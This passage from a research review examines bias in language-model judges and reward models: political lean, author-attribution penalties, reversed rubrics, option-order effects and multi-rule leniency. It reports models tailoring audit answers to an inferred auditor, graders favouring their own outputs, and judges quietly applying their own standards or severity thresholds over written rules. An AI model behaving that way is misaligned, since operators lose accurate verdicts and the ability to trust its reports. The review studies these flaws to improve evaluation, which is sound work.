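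The lean also varied by topic, and on some topics it reversed, which a general preference for the left would not produce. The truth-trained models favoured left-leaning statements by 0.23 on labour unions, 0.11 on renewable energy and 0.07 on climate change, but favoured right-leaning statements by 0.15 on the death penalty and 0.03 on taxation. Each figure is the average lean in the researchers' regression plus its adjustment for that topic. The models trained on human preferences also favoured the right on taxation.

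Some of the lean may reflect factual accuracy. If left-leaning statements about the climate more often agree with the scientific evidence, a model trained to reward truth ought to prefer them. This explanation is less convincing for labour unions, where statements for or against them are largely value judgements. GPT-3.5 may also have written the two sides unequally well, perhaps by giving one side more checkable claims. The 12 combinations share the same test statements and closely related base models, so they are much weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments.

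Another possibility is that the lean was in Pythia before any reward training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give good evidence for such inheritance, although they studied moral vocabulary and not party politics. They gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work they had found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference ratings.

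They tested how general this was using ten leading reward models, 54 versions of the question, and lists of words that psychologists had sorted by theme. Models built on Llama ranked words about achievement and ability higher than models built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words about relationships higher. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed.

They found the same difference in the underlying language models. Training with a reward raises the probability of an answer by a factor that depends exponentially on the reward, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities can stand in for the reward that would turn one into the other. The researchers scored each token with

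score = ½(p + q)·(ln q − ln p)

Here p is the probability Gemma gives the token as its answer, and q is the probability Llama gives it. The first factor keeps odd tokens that neither model would use from dominating the result. Out of about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest. "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The difference in values between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then held steady. The two became close after about 100,000 preference pairs, but models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from both at that point. In a pair of reward models from other researchers, whose training method preserves more of the base model, the difference was still large after more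 than 630,000 pairs.

The experiment shows how a judge could have values that appear nowhere in its preference data, so a developer who inspected the ratings for political content would not find them. However, the experiment used one-word answers, which are very different from the essays and posts that judges usually score, and a preference for the word "freedom" doesn't mean that a reward model would score a letter against rent control higher.

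### Opinions as a guide to verdicts

Most research on the politics of finished chatbots uses questionnaires. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), every model tested landed in the economically left and socially libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass. Two years earlier, Feng and colleagues had found models in all four quadrants, and many of the older models fell on the socially conservative side. They suggested that models trained on books had learned from more conservative text than models trained on the web, and that human feedback might also have contributed to the differences.

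Research on the political slant of models' writing has found a similar lean. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a study in which text written by language models resembled the language of Democratic members of the US Congress more than that of Republicans. It also describes a study in which people saw a left slant in many models' answers but preferred neutral answers.

Models' answers to political questionnaires depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave three sets of political questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With no information about the person asking, all six leaned left, scoring between −1.23 and −0.42 on a scale from −2 to 2 on the Political Compass questions. When the person appeared to be a conservative Republican, their answers moved to the right. Rightward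 shifts were eight times as large as leftward ones.

According to the paper, models adjust to their audience, and an unmarked question already suggests a left-leaning researcher. Its evidence is that the models furthest to the left moved furthest to the right. But a model that already gives left-wing answers has more room to move right than left, which could produce the same pattern. With only six models, it is hard to tell which explanation is correct. Either way, the models leaned left under the default wording on a large majority of politically salient questions.

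*Arbiters of Ambivalence* reports that GPT-4o usually took a side on disputed questions when the prompt didn't mention neutrality as an option. The researchers therefore offered a neutral answer in all their main tests, which makes it fairer to compare how a model answers with how it judges.

There is less evidence on verdicts. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4's ratings of the political bias of news sources differed slightly from human ratings, in a left-leaning direction. Rating news sources is a real judging task, but a small average difference from people wouldn't show how GPT-4 scores two equally good arguments.

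### Judges on disputed questions

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on questions that divide people, from moral dilemmas and political controversies to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. When answering directly, a model could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. For the judging test, it wrote an answer of up to 100 words for each side. Another copy of the model then either compared the two answers for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, with a tie allowed, or scored each separately from 0 to 10.

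All five models were much less neutral when comparing answers than when giving their own. Scoring answers separately produced more ties than comparing them, but the judges still took sides on political controversies, matters of taste and unsolved scientific questions more often than they did when answering. An operator who sees one of these models decline to take a position in conversation therefore can't assume it will be as neutral when judging.

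The judges' written reasons give some idea of what decided the outcome, and the preferences they show don't all belong to one political side. In moral dilemmas, the judges often favoured saving more lives. On scientific questions with mixed results, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections, they tended to answer "no". They promoted vegetarianism for health and environmental reasons, and relied on constitutional precedent in disputes over US citizenship.

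The tie rate is a crude measure of lean, however. A judge asked for the more helpful answer should pick the better-written one, and the model that wrote the answers may have argued one side better. Chance also breaks ties. If a judge with no lean gave each of two equally good answers a 7, an 8 or a 9 at random, the scores would match, and the judge would count as neutral, only a third of the time. A judge shows a political lean only if it favours the same side across many questions and many versions of the answers. The researchers also found that a judge's tie rate hardly changed when different models supplied the arguments in a debate. They read this as a sign of a built-in stance, but it could equally reflect a consistent tendency to avoid ties.

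Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025), in *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, measured which side judges favoured. They had seven open models write a Democratic and a Republican article on each of 1,000 political topics, and a socialist and a capitalist article for each of 1,048 economic headlines. For each topic or headline, each model then chose between its own two articles, which were unlabelled and in random order. The table shows the percentage of political pairs in which each model chose the Democratic article, and the percentage of economic pairs in which it chose the socialist one.

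| Model | Democratic | Socialist |
|---|---|---|
| Command R (Cohere) | 52 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 54 | 47 |
| Ministral 8B (Mistral) | 59 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 59 | 67 |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 67 | 54 |
| GLM-4 9B (THUDM) | 74 | 59 |
| Phi-4 14B (Microsoft) | 76 | 49 |

Each figure is based on about 1,000 choices, so anything within 3 points of 50% could be chance. Six models clearly preferred Democratic articles, but the results differ on economics. The two models developed in China leaned most strongly towards socialist articles, while Command R leaned towards capitalist ones. Phi-4 had the strongest Democratic preference and no economic preference, so a single left–right score would describe it badly.

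The choice of options also changed these results. Llama had split nearly evenly between the Democratic and Republican articles in the first test. When the researchers added an article written with no political instruction, Llama chose the Democratic article 49% of the time, the uninstructed one 34% and the Republican one 17%, a fairly strong preference that had not shown up in the first test.

Every model judged only its own articles, so the cause of a preference is hard to identify. Phi-4 may favour Democratic positions when it judges, or it may write better Democratic articles and then judge them correctly. Having all seven models judge the same set of articles would have separated these explanations. The question "which article do you prefer?" also contains no criterion, so even a consistent preference does not violate the instructions. When Kennedy and colleagues asked for the least biased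 article instead, some models' choices changed considerably, particularly Qwen's and Mistral's. A rubric that names the quality to judge might reduce the political preference, though they did not test one for quality of argument.

In another test, on economic articles, the models identified the neutral article with 68% to 85% accuracy. They could often recognise a slant, yet in many cases they still preferred slanted articles. Asking a model whether a text is biased is therefore a poor way to find out whether the bias would affect the score it gives.

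None of these studies measured opinions, writing and verdicts together in one model. Feng and colleagues measured opinions and verdicts in the same small classifiers and found that both changed with the training text. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* compares chatbots' stated positions with their verdicts and finds that they differ in neutrality, but it doesn't test whether a model takes the same side in conversation and as a judge. Kennedy and colleagues had the same models write and judge, but told them which slant to write with. A left-leaning questionnaire score is therefore a reason to test a model as a judge, but it can't replace that test.

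### The same statement from a different author

A judge's political assumptions about the name or nationality attached to a text can also affect the verdict. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, from lockdowns to the war in Ukraine. All four then rated their agreement with each statement, from 0% to 100%, under ten conditions. One condition gave no source, and the others attributed the same words to a person, to someone from China, France or the United States, or to a language model.

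When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, most of all in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. Its average fell by about 6 points across all topics and by 24 on international politics. On international politics, Grok 2's fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by less than 3. Mistral's fell by 4.5 points, which could have been chance.

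DeepSeek Reasoner and Grok 2 seem to have marked statements down for being unexpected from the stated author. DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the source was "a person", and 0% when the source was "a person from China". Its reasoning included the expectation that a Chinese person would support the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated an argument for universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", because the argument did not match the American system. Germani and Spitale think this pattern is a learned shortcut rather than hostility to Chinese people, though training meant to avoid political controversy could also have caused it.

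The effect is hard to correct because the penalty depends on both the author and the position. If the judge instead subtracted the same amount from every Chinese author's score, as in the equation, an operator could add it back. The researchers saw no anti-Chinese effect on environmental topics, and on the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people. A single correction for nationality would therefore make some scores less accurate, so leaving out the source is again the better remedy.

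A model could give a letter a low agreement rating and still score the quality of its argument fairly. The result applies more directly to platforms that use models to check claims or rank information, because those tasks are close to rating agreement.

Germani and Spitale also argue from the high agreement when no source was named that models do not have the opposed ideologies that the press attributes to their developers. The data partly support this, since Grok 2 and o3-mini mostly agreed with each other's statements. The main exception was Taiwan, where DeepSeek Reasoner agreed only 56% with Grok 2's statements and 92% with its own. But the agreement can't show that the four models were neutral, since they may share a lean. The statements may also have been too balanced to dispute.

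### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

A judge's political leanings matter most when its task is to detect political bias. The four judges in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* were Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4. Grok 4 belongs to the family of xAI models that writes Grokipedia. Each judge read 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government in 145 countries and rated every article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to 2 (strongly biased in favour). The researchers took the politicians' ideology from experts' ratings of their parties, so that the judges did not influence who counted as right-wing.

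DeepSeek rated 87% of articles neutral and Claude only 25%. Grok, like the other models, found more bias in Grokipedia, which is mild evidence against self-preference. But its ratings differed least between the encyclopedias, which a slight preference for its own writing could explain.

In Grokipedia, articles about politicians were rated 0.22 points more favourable for each standard deviation further right the politician was on economic policy. In Wikipedia, the difference was close to zero. For each standard deviation increase in a party's support for equality for LGBT people, articles about its politicians were rated 0.10 points less favourable in Grokipedia and 0.08 points more favourable in Wikipedia.

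The study is better evidence about the difference between the encyclopedias than about where either stands, because a lean shared by all four judges could shift both scores equally. Suppose the judges read any article about a right-wing politician as more flattering than it is, which adds 0.10 to both figures for economic policy. The true values would then be about 0.12 for Grokipedia and −0.10 for Wikipedia. Grokipedia would still favour right-wing politicians relative to Wikipedia by the same amount, but Wikipedia would no longer look neutral. Even the measured difference is reliable only if the judges treat both kinds of prose alike, and no human raters checked them.

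The prompt also defined neutrality along the lines of Wikipedia's own policy, which critics might say influenced the labels. The researchers removed the definition and repeated the ratings on 100 pairs, and 86% of the labels stayed the same, so the definition had little effect. But the judges may still have applied Wikipedia's idea of neutral writing, because language models commonly train on Wikipedia and could have learned it there.

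In a later comparison with Wikipedia, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) conclude instead that Grokipedia exaggerates the political spectrum and does not favour one party. They studied biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, the Grokipedia biography read as if its author were more conservative than Wikipedia's, but for the most liberal politicians it read as if its author were further left. Among politicians with congressional voting records, more conservative politicians had biographies with more conservative apparent authors on both sites, but the relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia.

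The two studies measured different things, since an article can sound conservative without flattering its subject. Also, only 75 of the 1,394 politicians in the earlier study were American. Still, an audit that reported only an average lean for each encyclopedia would miss the stretching, because shifts to the left and right would partly cancel.

### What would count as neutral

Any claim that a judge leans left or right needs a neutral point to measure from, and researchers use different ones. The Political Compass uses the middle of its scales. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* mainly uses ties, and where it has the data, it also compares judges with how human answers were divided. The Grokipedia study uses a written policy. A judge can be neutral by one of these standards and biased by another. For example, a judge that always returns a tie doesn't reflect public opinion on a question where most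 people take one side.

Factual disputes make it harder to decide when a judge should treat a disagreement as evenly balanced. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* includes the question of whether Adam and Eve were historical figures, but concedes that people may disagree about whether such questions have a settled answer. It also accepts that developers may want a model to take a side on some divisive matters, such as the rules on alcohol in countries with different laws. A judge that treated every political disagreement as evenly balanced would score false claims too generously.

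*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* argues that aligned models can't avoid leaning left. If that is right, an operator can't find an aligned judge with no political leaning, but many tasks don't require one. The newspaper only needs its judge to give equal scores to letters that are equal under the rubric, whatever the model would say about rent control in conversation. Gubelmann and Karray's pairs of logically equivalent inferences are a good test of this. Zahraei and colleagues' essays with the same structure and different conclusions are nearly as good, though some people would say that an argument for a harmful conclusion is worse for that reason.

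This approach works less well when the criterion itself requires a political judgement, as a rule against hate speech does. The labels that Feng and colleagues used as correct answers came from human annotators, who may have had political leanings. If so, a classifier could have scored higher on some groups partly because its politics matched the annotators'. A platform can avoid relying on someone else's politics by deciding a set of hard cases itself and measuring the judge against those decisions.

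## When the judge applies its own standard instead of the written rule

A language model learns in pretraining which posts people usually call hate speech, and instruction tuning adds its developer's view of what is acceptable. When a platform gives the model a written policy, the model's verdicts can follow either that policy or what it learned earlier. The two agree on most posts, so high accuracy doesn't show which one the model used. A tester can find out by changing the policy, keeping the posts the same, and checking whether the verdicts change as the new policy requires.

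### Four posts and two policies

Suppose a platform is choosing between two policies on hate speech. The permissive one bans only calls for violence against people because of their nationality. The strict one also bans insults based on nationality and calls to exclude people because of it. The last column of the table shows the verdicts of a judge that ignores both policies and removes whatever it has learned to treat as hateful.

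| Post | Correct under the permissive policy | Correct under the strict policy | Judge that ignores the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's go and beat up some Belgians tonight." | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| "Belgians are stupid, every one of them." | Keep | Remove | Remove |
| "Nobody here should rent to Belgians." | Keep | Remove | Keep |
| "Belgian beer is overrated." | Keep | Keep | Keep |

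This judge labels three out of four posts correctly under either policy, so an accuracy test would give it 75% both times. But it gives the insult and the post about renting the same verdicts under both policies, even though the correct label for each changes.

The other two posts are useful because their labels stay the same. A judge that reacts to the stern tone of the strict policy, and not to its content, might start removing complaints about beer. In terms of the equation for a verdict,

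score under new rule − score under old rule = b·(Q′ − Q) + (a′ − a) + error

Q and Q′ are the post's merit under the old and new rules. The terms for style and agreement cancel because the post is the same, provided the new rule doesn't change how strongly the judge responds to them. Posts whose merit is the same under both rules show whether the judge has become harsher overall (a′ − a), and the rest show how closely it follows the rule (*b*). Other tests measure *c* and *d* by keeping the rule and changing the content.

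### Reversing a medical criterion

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with specific criteria written by clinicians. They took 1,000 conversations with answers from a Gemma model and a Llama model, had another model (Mistral 7B) reverse the meaning of the criteria, and checked the results by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5 7B, should then have reversed its verdicts, but it did so for only 16.8% of the Gemma answers and 32.2% of the Llama answers.

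Even a perfect judge might not have reached 100%. If a criterion asks for advice to see a doctor and the reversed criterion asks for advice not to, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both. The judge also often missed changes in the answers. When the researchers kept the criterion and had Mistral write one answer that met it and another that violated it, the verdict changed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The low figures may mean that a small, old model applies any criterion poorly, so they are weak evidence that it has a firm standard of its own. Larger judges could do much better on the same test.

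Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone. It did better than chance, and in some cases scored above 0.8 out of 1. They find this worrying because the verdict ought to depend on the answer being judged. But they acknowledge that the classifier could have learned which criteria are harder to meet, so they went on to reverse the criteria.

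### Scales that run backwards

A change to the rubric that leaves its meaning alone should leave the scores alone too. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by numbering the levels of a scale backwards, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. They converted each reversed score back to the usual scale with

converted score = lowest score + highest score − reversed score

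which is 6 − s for a score of s on a scale from 1 to 5. They then counted how often the converted score matched the score on the normal scale. Judges also disagree with themselves when nothing has changed, so the researchers scored everything a second time on the normal scale and calculated

loss from reversal = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between normal and reversed runs

After this correction, reversing the scale lowered Gemma 4 31B's consistency in scoring summaries by about 17 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by about 4. Without the correction, the two models look equally reliable, since Gemma gave matching scores on the two scales for 80.8% of items and GPT-5.4 for 81.9%. But across two normal runs, Gemma's scores matched for 97.7% of items and GPT-5.4's for only 86.2%.

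Across seven judges and five sets of test items, reversing the scale lowered agreement in 34 of 35 combinations, and by more than 2 points in 30. The largest loss was 33 points, for Gemma on a scale from 1 to 10. These losses suggest that judges still give a 5 some of its usual meaning when the rubric defines it differently. They don't show that the judges read the scale upside down, because the measure treats a move from 4 to 3 the same as a move from 5 to 1. Few operators would number a scale backwards, but many define a familiar word or number in an unfamiliar way, and judges could carry over the usual meaning there too.

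For six of the seven judges, reversal had the least effect on scores for a summary's consistency with its source, and the most on scores for coherence or relevance. This may be because a judge can check consistency against the source text but has to decide for itself how coherent a summary needs to be. Wu and Henriksson's steered graders similarly differed more on essays than on science questions. Kim and colleagues treat this explanation only as a hypothesis, because safety was among the most affected qualities in another set of items even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

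### The order of the options

A judge with a five-level rubric is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and it may prefer an option because of its position in the list. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models score each text under ten orderings of the levels. Each score appeared twice in each position, so a judge with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose the first option more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), and the larger gpt-oss-120b had almost no preference.

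When a judge scored several criteria in one reply, their order also affected the scores. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by as much as 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

To test whether the order of the levels affects decisions, Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt, first with the levels in the usual order and then with the order varied. The winner changed for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Most of these changes probably involved answers with nearly equal scores, since gpt-oss-120b changed its winner for 21% to 38% of prompts despite having little preference for where a level appears. But if a developer trains the next model only on winning answers, even changes between nearly equal answers alter its training data.

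Averaging reduces both problems. Kim and colleagues scored each item once on the normal scale and once on the reversed one. The average agreed better with human ratings than the normal score did in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and dataset, though the correlation never rose by more than 0.04. This doubles the number of scoring runs, and some of the gain may come simply from averaging two scores. For order, Xu and colleagues found that averaging over three different orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten different orders gave, while running one order ten times gave only 8%. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, but showing it a worked example at each end of the scale reduced the preference for certain positions by about a third.

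These methods remove the effects of the rubric's layout. But if a judge applies its own standard for what makes a summary coherent, it will do so in every ordering, so averaging won't remove it.

### One rule among many

Operators often give a judge a long list of rules at once, and the surrounding rules can change how it applies each one. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, using 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, checked 500 conversations between users and AI models, first against the whole list and then against one rule at a time.

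Every judge was more lenient when given the whole list of rules. Depending on the judge, verdicts on 37 to 45 of the 57 rules shifted by more than chance would explain, nearly always towards finding fewer violations. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as being concise, but all six judges also found fewer violations of a rule against pursuing objectives other than the ones a model was given.

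In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and an AI model replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was shown only that rule, but found no violation when it was shown all 57 rules. In the reasoning that Liao and colleagues published on their project page, the judge found no major violations and at most a minor concern about a missing safety disclaimer. The rule makes no exception for minor violations, so the judge seems to have added its own threshold for severity.

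The researchers also measured how often a judge contradicts itself. They coded "violated" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "not violated" as 0. Breaking any rule breaks the ruleset, so a consistent judge should satisfy

verdict on the whole ruleset = highest verdict on any single rule

With two rules, judges failed this test on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations. With all 57, they failed it on 40% to 80%.

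Part of that increase would occur even without leniency. Suppose a judge that sees one rule at a time wrongly finds a violation in 1% of calls. Over 57 independent calls, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁷, or about 44%, and any false alarm would make a correct verdict on the whole list look inconsistent. The judges might also be too strict with single rules, if being asked about one rule suggests that someone has broken it. Liao and colleagues had no correct labels for the conversations, so they can show that the two kinds of verdict conflict but not which one is wrong.

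Some of their cases could be judged either way. A passenger who felt "buzzed" asked about taking over from a much drunker driver, and an AI model urged them to switch seats at once. gpt-oss-120b found that the reply might encourage illegal behaviour when it was given one rule, but said the reply encouraged safe behaviour when it was given all 57. Lawyers also interpret one provision in light of others, as the researchers point out, but legal systems usually state which provision prevails. A judge model makes that choice in its reasoning, and the people who wrote the rules may never see it.

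### Words that leave the decision to the model

A judge can't closely follow a rule that doesn't settle the case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. A word may have several distinct meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Or it may have one meaning with no clear boundary, as "tall" does. Many words in moderation policies have both problems. A rule against emotionally harmful posts specifies the kind of harm but not how much distress is too much, so the model has to decide that from its training.

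People who apply vague rules also have to fill the gaps, and rule-makers sometimes leave a word open to cover cases they didn't foresee. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept this but argue that models differ from people. Courts and institutions usually interpret a term through a known procedure and give reasons that people can challenge. A single model may apply one interpretation to a huge number of cases, and users tend to treat its confident answer as final.

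The evaluation in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) relies on such words. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The immigration questions included a neutral one about the role of the border, one that called border policy racist militarisation, and one that called migration an invasion.

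The grader was GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. It checked each ChatGPT reply for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying that view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of a question that has several legitimate viewpoints
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

The grader listed problems and gave a score for each fault, then gave an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The highest averages were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, both older models, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Replies to neutral or mildly slanted questions showed little bias. Emotionally charged questions produced more, and strongly liberal ones had a larger effect than strongly conservative ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies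 in real use show signs of political bias, but most of those replies have nothing to do with politics. If only 1% of all replies were political, up to 1% of political replies could be biased under this estimate.

Whether coverage is one-sided depends on which viewpoints are legitimate. A viewpoint might count as legitimate because many people hold it, experts take it seriously, or it is compatible with basic rights. Suppose a reply on vaccines and autism never mentions the belief that vaccines cause autism. The reply is one-sided if public support makes a view legitimate and enough people hold this one, but it is fine if legitimacy depends on scientific support. This evaluation uses the words "legitimate" and "biased", which Gur-Arieh and colleagues give as examples of ambiguous terms in the principles that AI developers train their models to follow.

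OpenAI narrowed the meaning somewhat by writing reference answers to illustrate its standard of objectivity and checking the grader's scores against them. Even these answers didn't score zero for bias. OpenAI attributes this to a strict rubric, but it could also be that the grader judges bias slightly differently from the people who wrote the answers.

The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models under test, which raises the problem of self-preference. It may share a standard of balance with the newer models, which would inflate their scores. To check this, the company could write one definition of "legitimate" based on public opinion and another based on expert evidence, then have the grader score the same replies under each. If the scores hardly changed, the grader would be using its own definition.

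### Training on policies that contradict each other

A precise rule helps only if the judge follows it where it departs from the usual view. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, tried to teach a small model to do this by training it on posts that have one label under one policy and the opposite label under another. A model that applies the usual view to the post without reading the policy will get one of the two labels wrong.

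They worked in seven areas, including hate speech, harassment, self-harm and drug sales. For each area they began with a moderately strict policy and wrote four others, ranging from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also made three to five versions of each policy by removing a definition or a subcategory, such as one protected group from a list. This gave about 15 to 25 policies for an area, and the same posts were labelled under all of them. If the list leaves out a group most people would expect it to include, a model can't label posts correctly just by recognising what hate speech usually looks like.

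Reading every post under every policy would have taken people far too long, so the team used a method they call binocular labelling. They wrote a policy and had Claude 3 Opus reword it without changing its meaning. They then ran SafetyKit, a moderation tool based on GPT-4, on the same posts with each wording. Where the two labels differed, a person chose the one that better fitted the original policy, and the team rewrote the passages that had caused confusion. They repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 0.9, where

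F1 = 2·P·R / (P + R)

In a classifier's F1 score, precision (P) is the share of flagged posts that break the policy, and recall (R) is the share of policy-breaking posts that the classifier flags.

The weakness of this method is that GPT-4 produced both sets of labels. If it applies its own definition of an insult under both wordings of a policy, the labels agree and nobody reviews the post. The finished model may then have learned GPT-4's interpretation of the policy where the team thought the wording was unambiguous.

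The team trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on the results and tested it on posts and policy versions it had not seen. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

| Content | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 |
| Hate speech, outside dataset (Ethos) | 84 | 84 | 74 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | 49 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 |

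CoPE did at least as well as GPT-4o in every row, although it is small enough to run on a single graphics card. Its advantage disappears on Ethos, the only test in the table that the team didn't build. The labels CoPE trained on came from the same process as the correct answers in the team's own tests, and GPT-4o had no such training. On harassment, GPT-4o flagged only 17% of the posts that broke the policy, but every post it flagged was a violation. It seems more likely that GPT-4o was applying a narrower definition of harassment than that it couldn't recognise it.

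The results also don't show how often CoPE changes its verdict when the policy requires it. A judge with one fixed standard can score fairly well under several policies, as the four posts about Belgians illustrate. The team didn't report the most useful comparison, which would be with a second Gemma model trained on the same number of posts under policies that never conflict. Without it, it is hard to tell how much of CoPE's performance comes from the conflicting policies rather than from ordinary training on moderation. The new policies in the test were variations on the ones used in training, so the results provide little evidence of how CoPE would handle a policy on an entirely different subject.

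Chakrabarti and colleagues left out criteria that require the model to judge whether a claim is true or what an author intended. They think the method works only for policies precise enough that people agree on the labels almost every time. A newspaper's rule about quality of argument would probably not be precise enough. They also tested only English text and have not checked whether CoPE treats different groups of people equally.

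### Making a judge agree with itself

An operator who can't retrain a judge might ask it to go through the rules one by one. Liao and colleagues required their judges to give a verdict on every rule before giving one on the whole list. This made three of the six judges more consistent and two others, Muse Glimmer 30B and Claude Haiku 5.5, less consistent. The overall verdict nearly always matched the judge's verdicts on the individual rules, so the judges could combine verdicts correctly. But on many rules, the judges were still more lenient when they saw the rule in a list than when they saw it alone.

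Another option is to require the judge to quote the text in support of each verdict. Kumar found that misleading labels influenced a judge's explanations less when the judge had to produce its evidence before stating a preference. An operator can also check a quotation far more easily than a general impression. But a quotation doesn't show that the judge applied the rule correctly. In the drunk driver case, gpt-oss-120b could have quoted the same sentence in support of either verdict.

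Retraining worked better than prompting. Liao and colleagues recorded Gemma 4 31B's verdicts on single rules, then used reinforcement learning to reward it whenever its verdict on the whole list matched the one those recorded verdicts implied. On new conversations, the share of inconsistent verdicts fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The model changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole list but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules, so it had mostly learned to stop overlooking violations that it would have found when checking one rule at a time. The average length of its reasoning also rose from 1,600 tokens to about 2,200.

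However, Gemma was trained to match its own earlier verdicts on single rules, so if those were too strict, it has learned to be too strict with the whole list as well. The researchers say that training verdicts on single rules to match the verdict on the whole list would be equally valid, and that developers should make the choice openly. An operator would need human verdicts on a sample of cases to know which direction is right. *FairJudge* similarly aims to train a judge to follow its rubric and to reach the same verdict whether it scores answers singly or compares them, but agreement between those two methods wouldn't show that either verdict was correct.

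Liao and colleagues also tried changing the rules instead of the judge. Their program, RuleForge, uses Gemma 4 31B to search for conversations on which the rules are ambiguous and to rewrite the rules more clearly. They ran it ten times and tested the two rulesets that had scored best during the search. With these rulesets, 17.8% and 21.4% of new conversations went from inconsistent to consistent, and about 4% went from consistent to inconsistent. Both rulesets added an explicit order of priority and exemptions from certain rules.

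Such additions can make verdicts agree by changing what the rules require. For example, an exemption for common over-the-counter products would make the two melatonin verdicts agree, but the judge would then approve the kind of advice that the original rule was meant to prevent. RuleForge penalizes departures from the original intent, but the researchers still want people to check every ruleset it produces.

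## How to test for hidden bias and for drift between versions

Unlike tests that change the rule, a test for political bias keeps the rule and changes the viewpoint of the text.

### Building matched pairs

A matched pair is two texts that deserve the same verdict under the rubric but differ in one feature the rubric doesn't cover, such as the newspaper's two letters on rent control.

The easiest way to make a pair is to swap a few words. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of political questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". A language model suggested the terms, and the researchers reviewed them. They measured models' opinions, not verdicts. The swap reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open models and 4.2% for closed ones. The researchers note that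 such terms aren't exact synonyms, because each can carry an assumption. A judge with a rule against demeaning language might have good reason to treat the two phrases differently.

Letters with opposite conclusions need more rewriting. The writer can keep the structure and reverse the claims, so that one letter cites a study in which rents fell and the other cites one in which they rose. If the real evidence favours one side and the rubric covers accuracy, a judge would be right to score that side higher. Inventing the town and the study mostly avoids this problem, but makes the letters less realistic. The writer may also argue one side better, so it helps to write each side's letter first in half the pairs.

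People, preferably not the letters' writers, then have to confirm that the two letters are equally good. Each rater should see only one letter from a pair, because someone who sees both will guess the purpose of the test. The raters should include equal numbers from each political side, and several should score each letter. Nagl describes 15 German mock exams, each graded by 15 or 16 people on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points, so one rater's score is weak evidence of merit.

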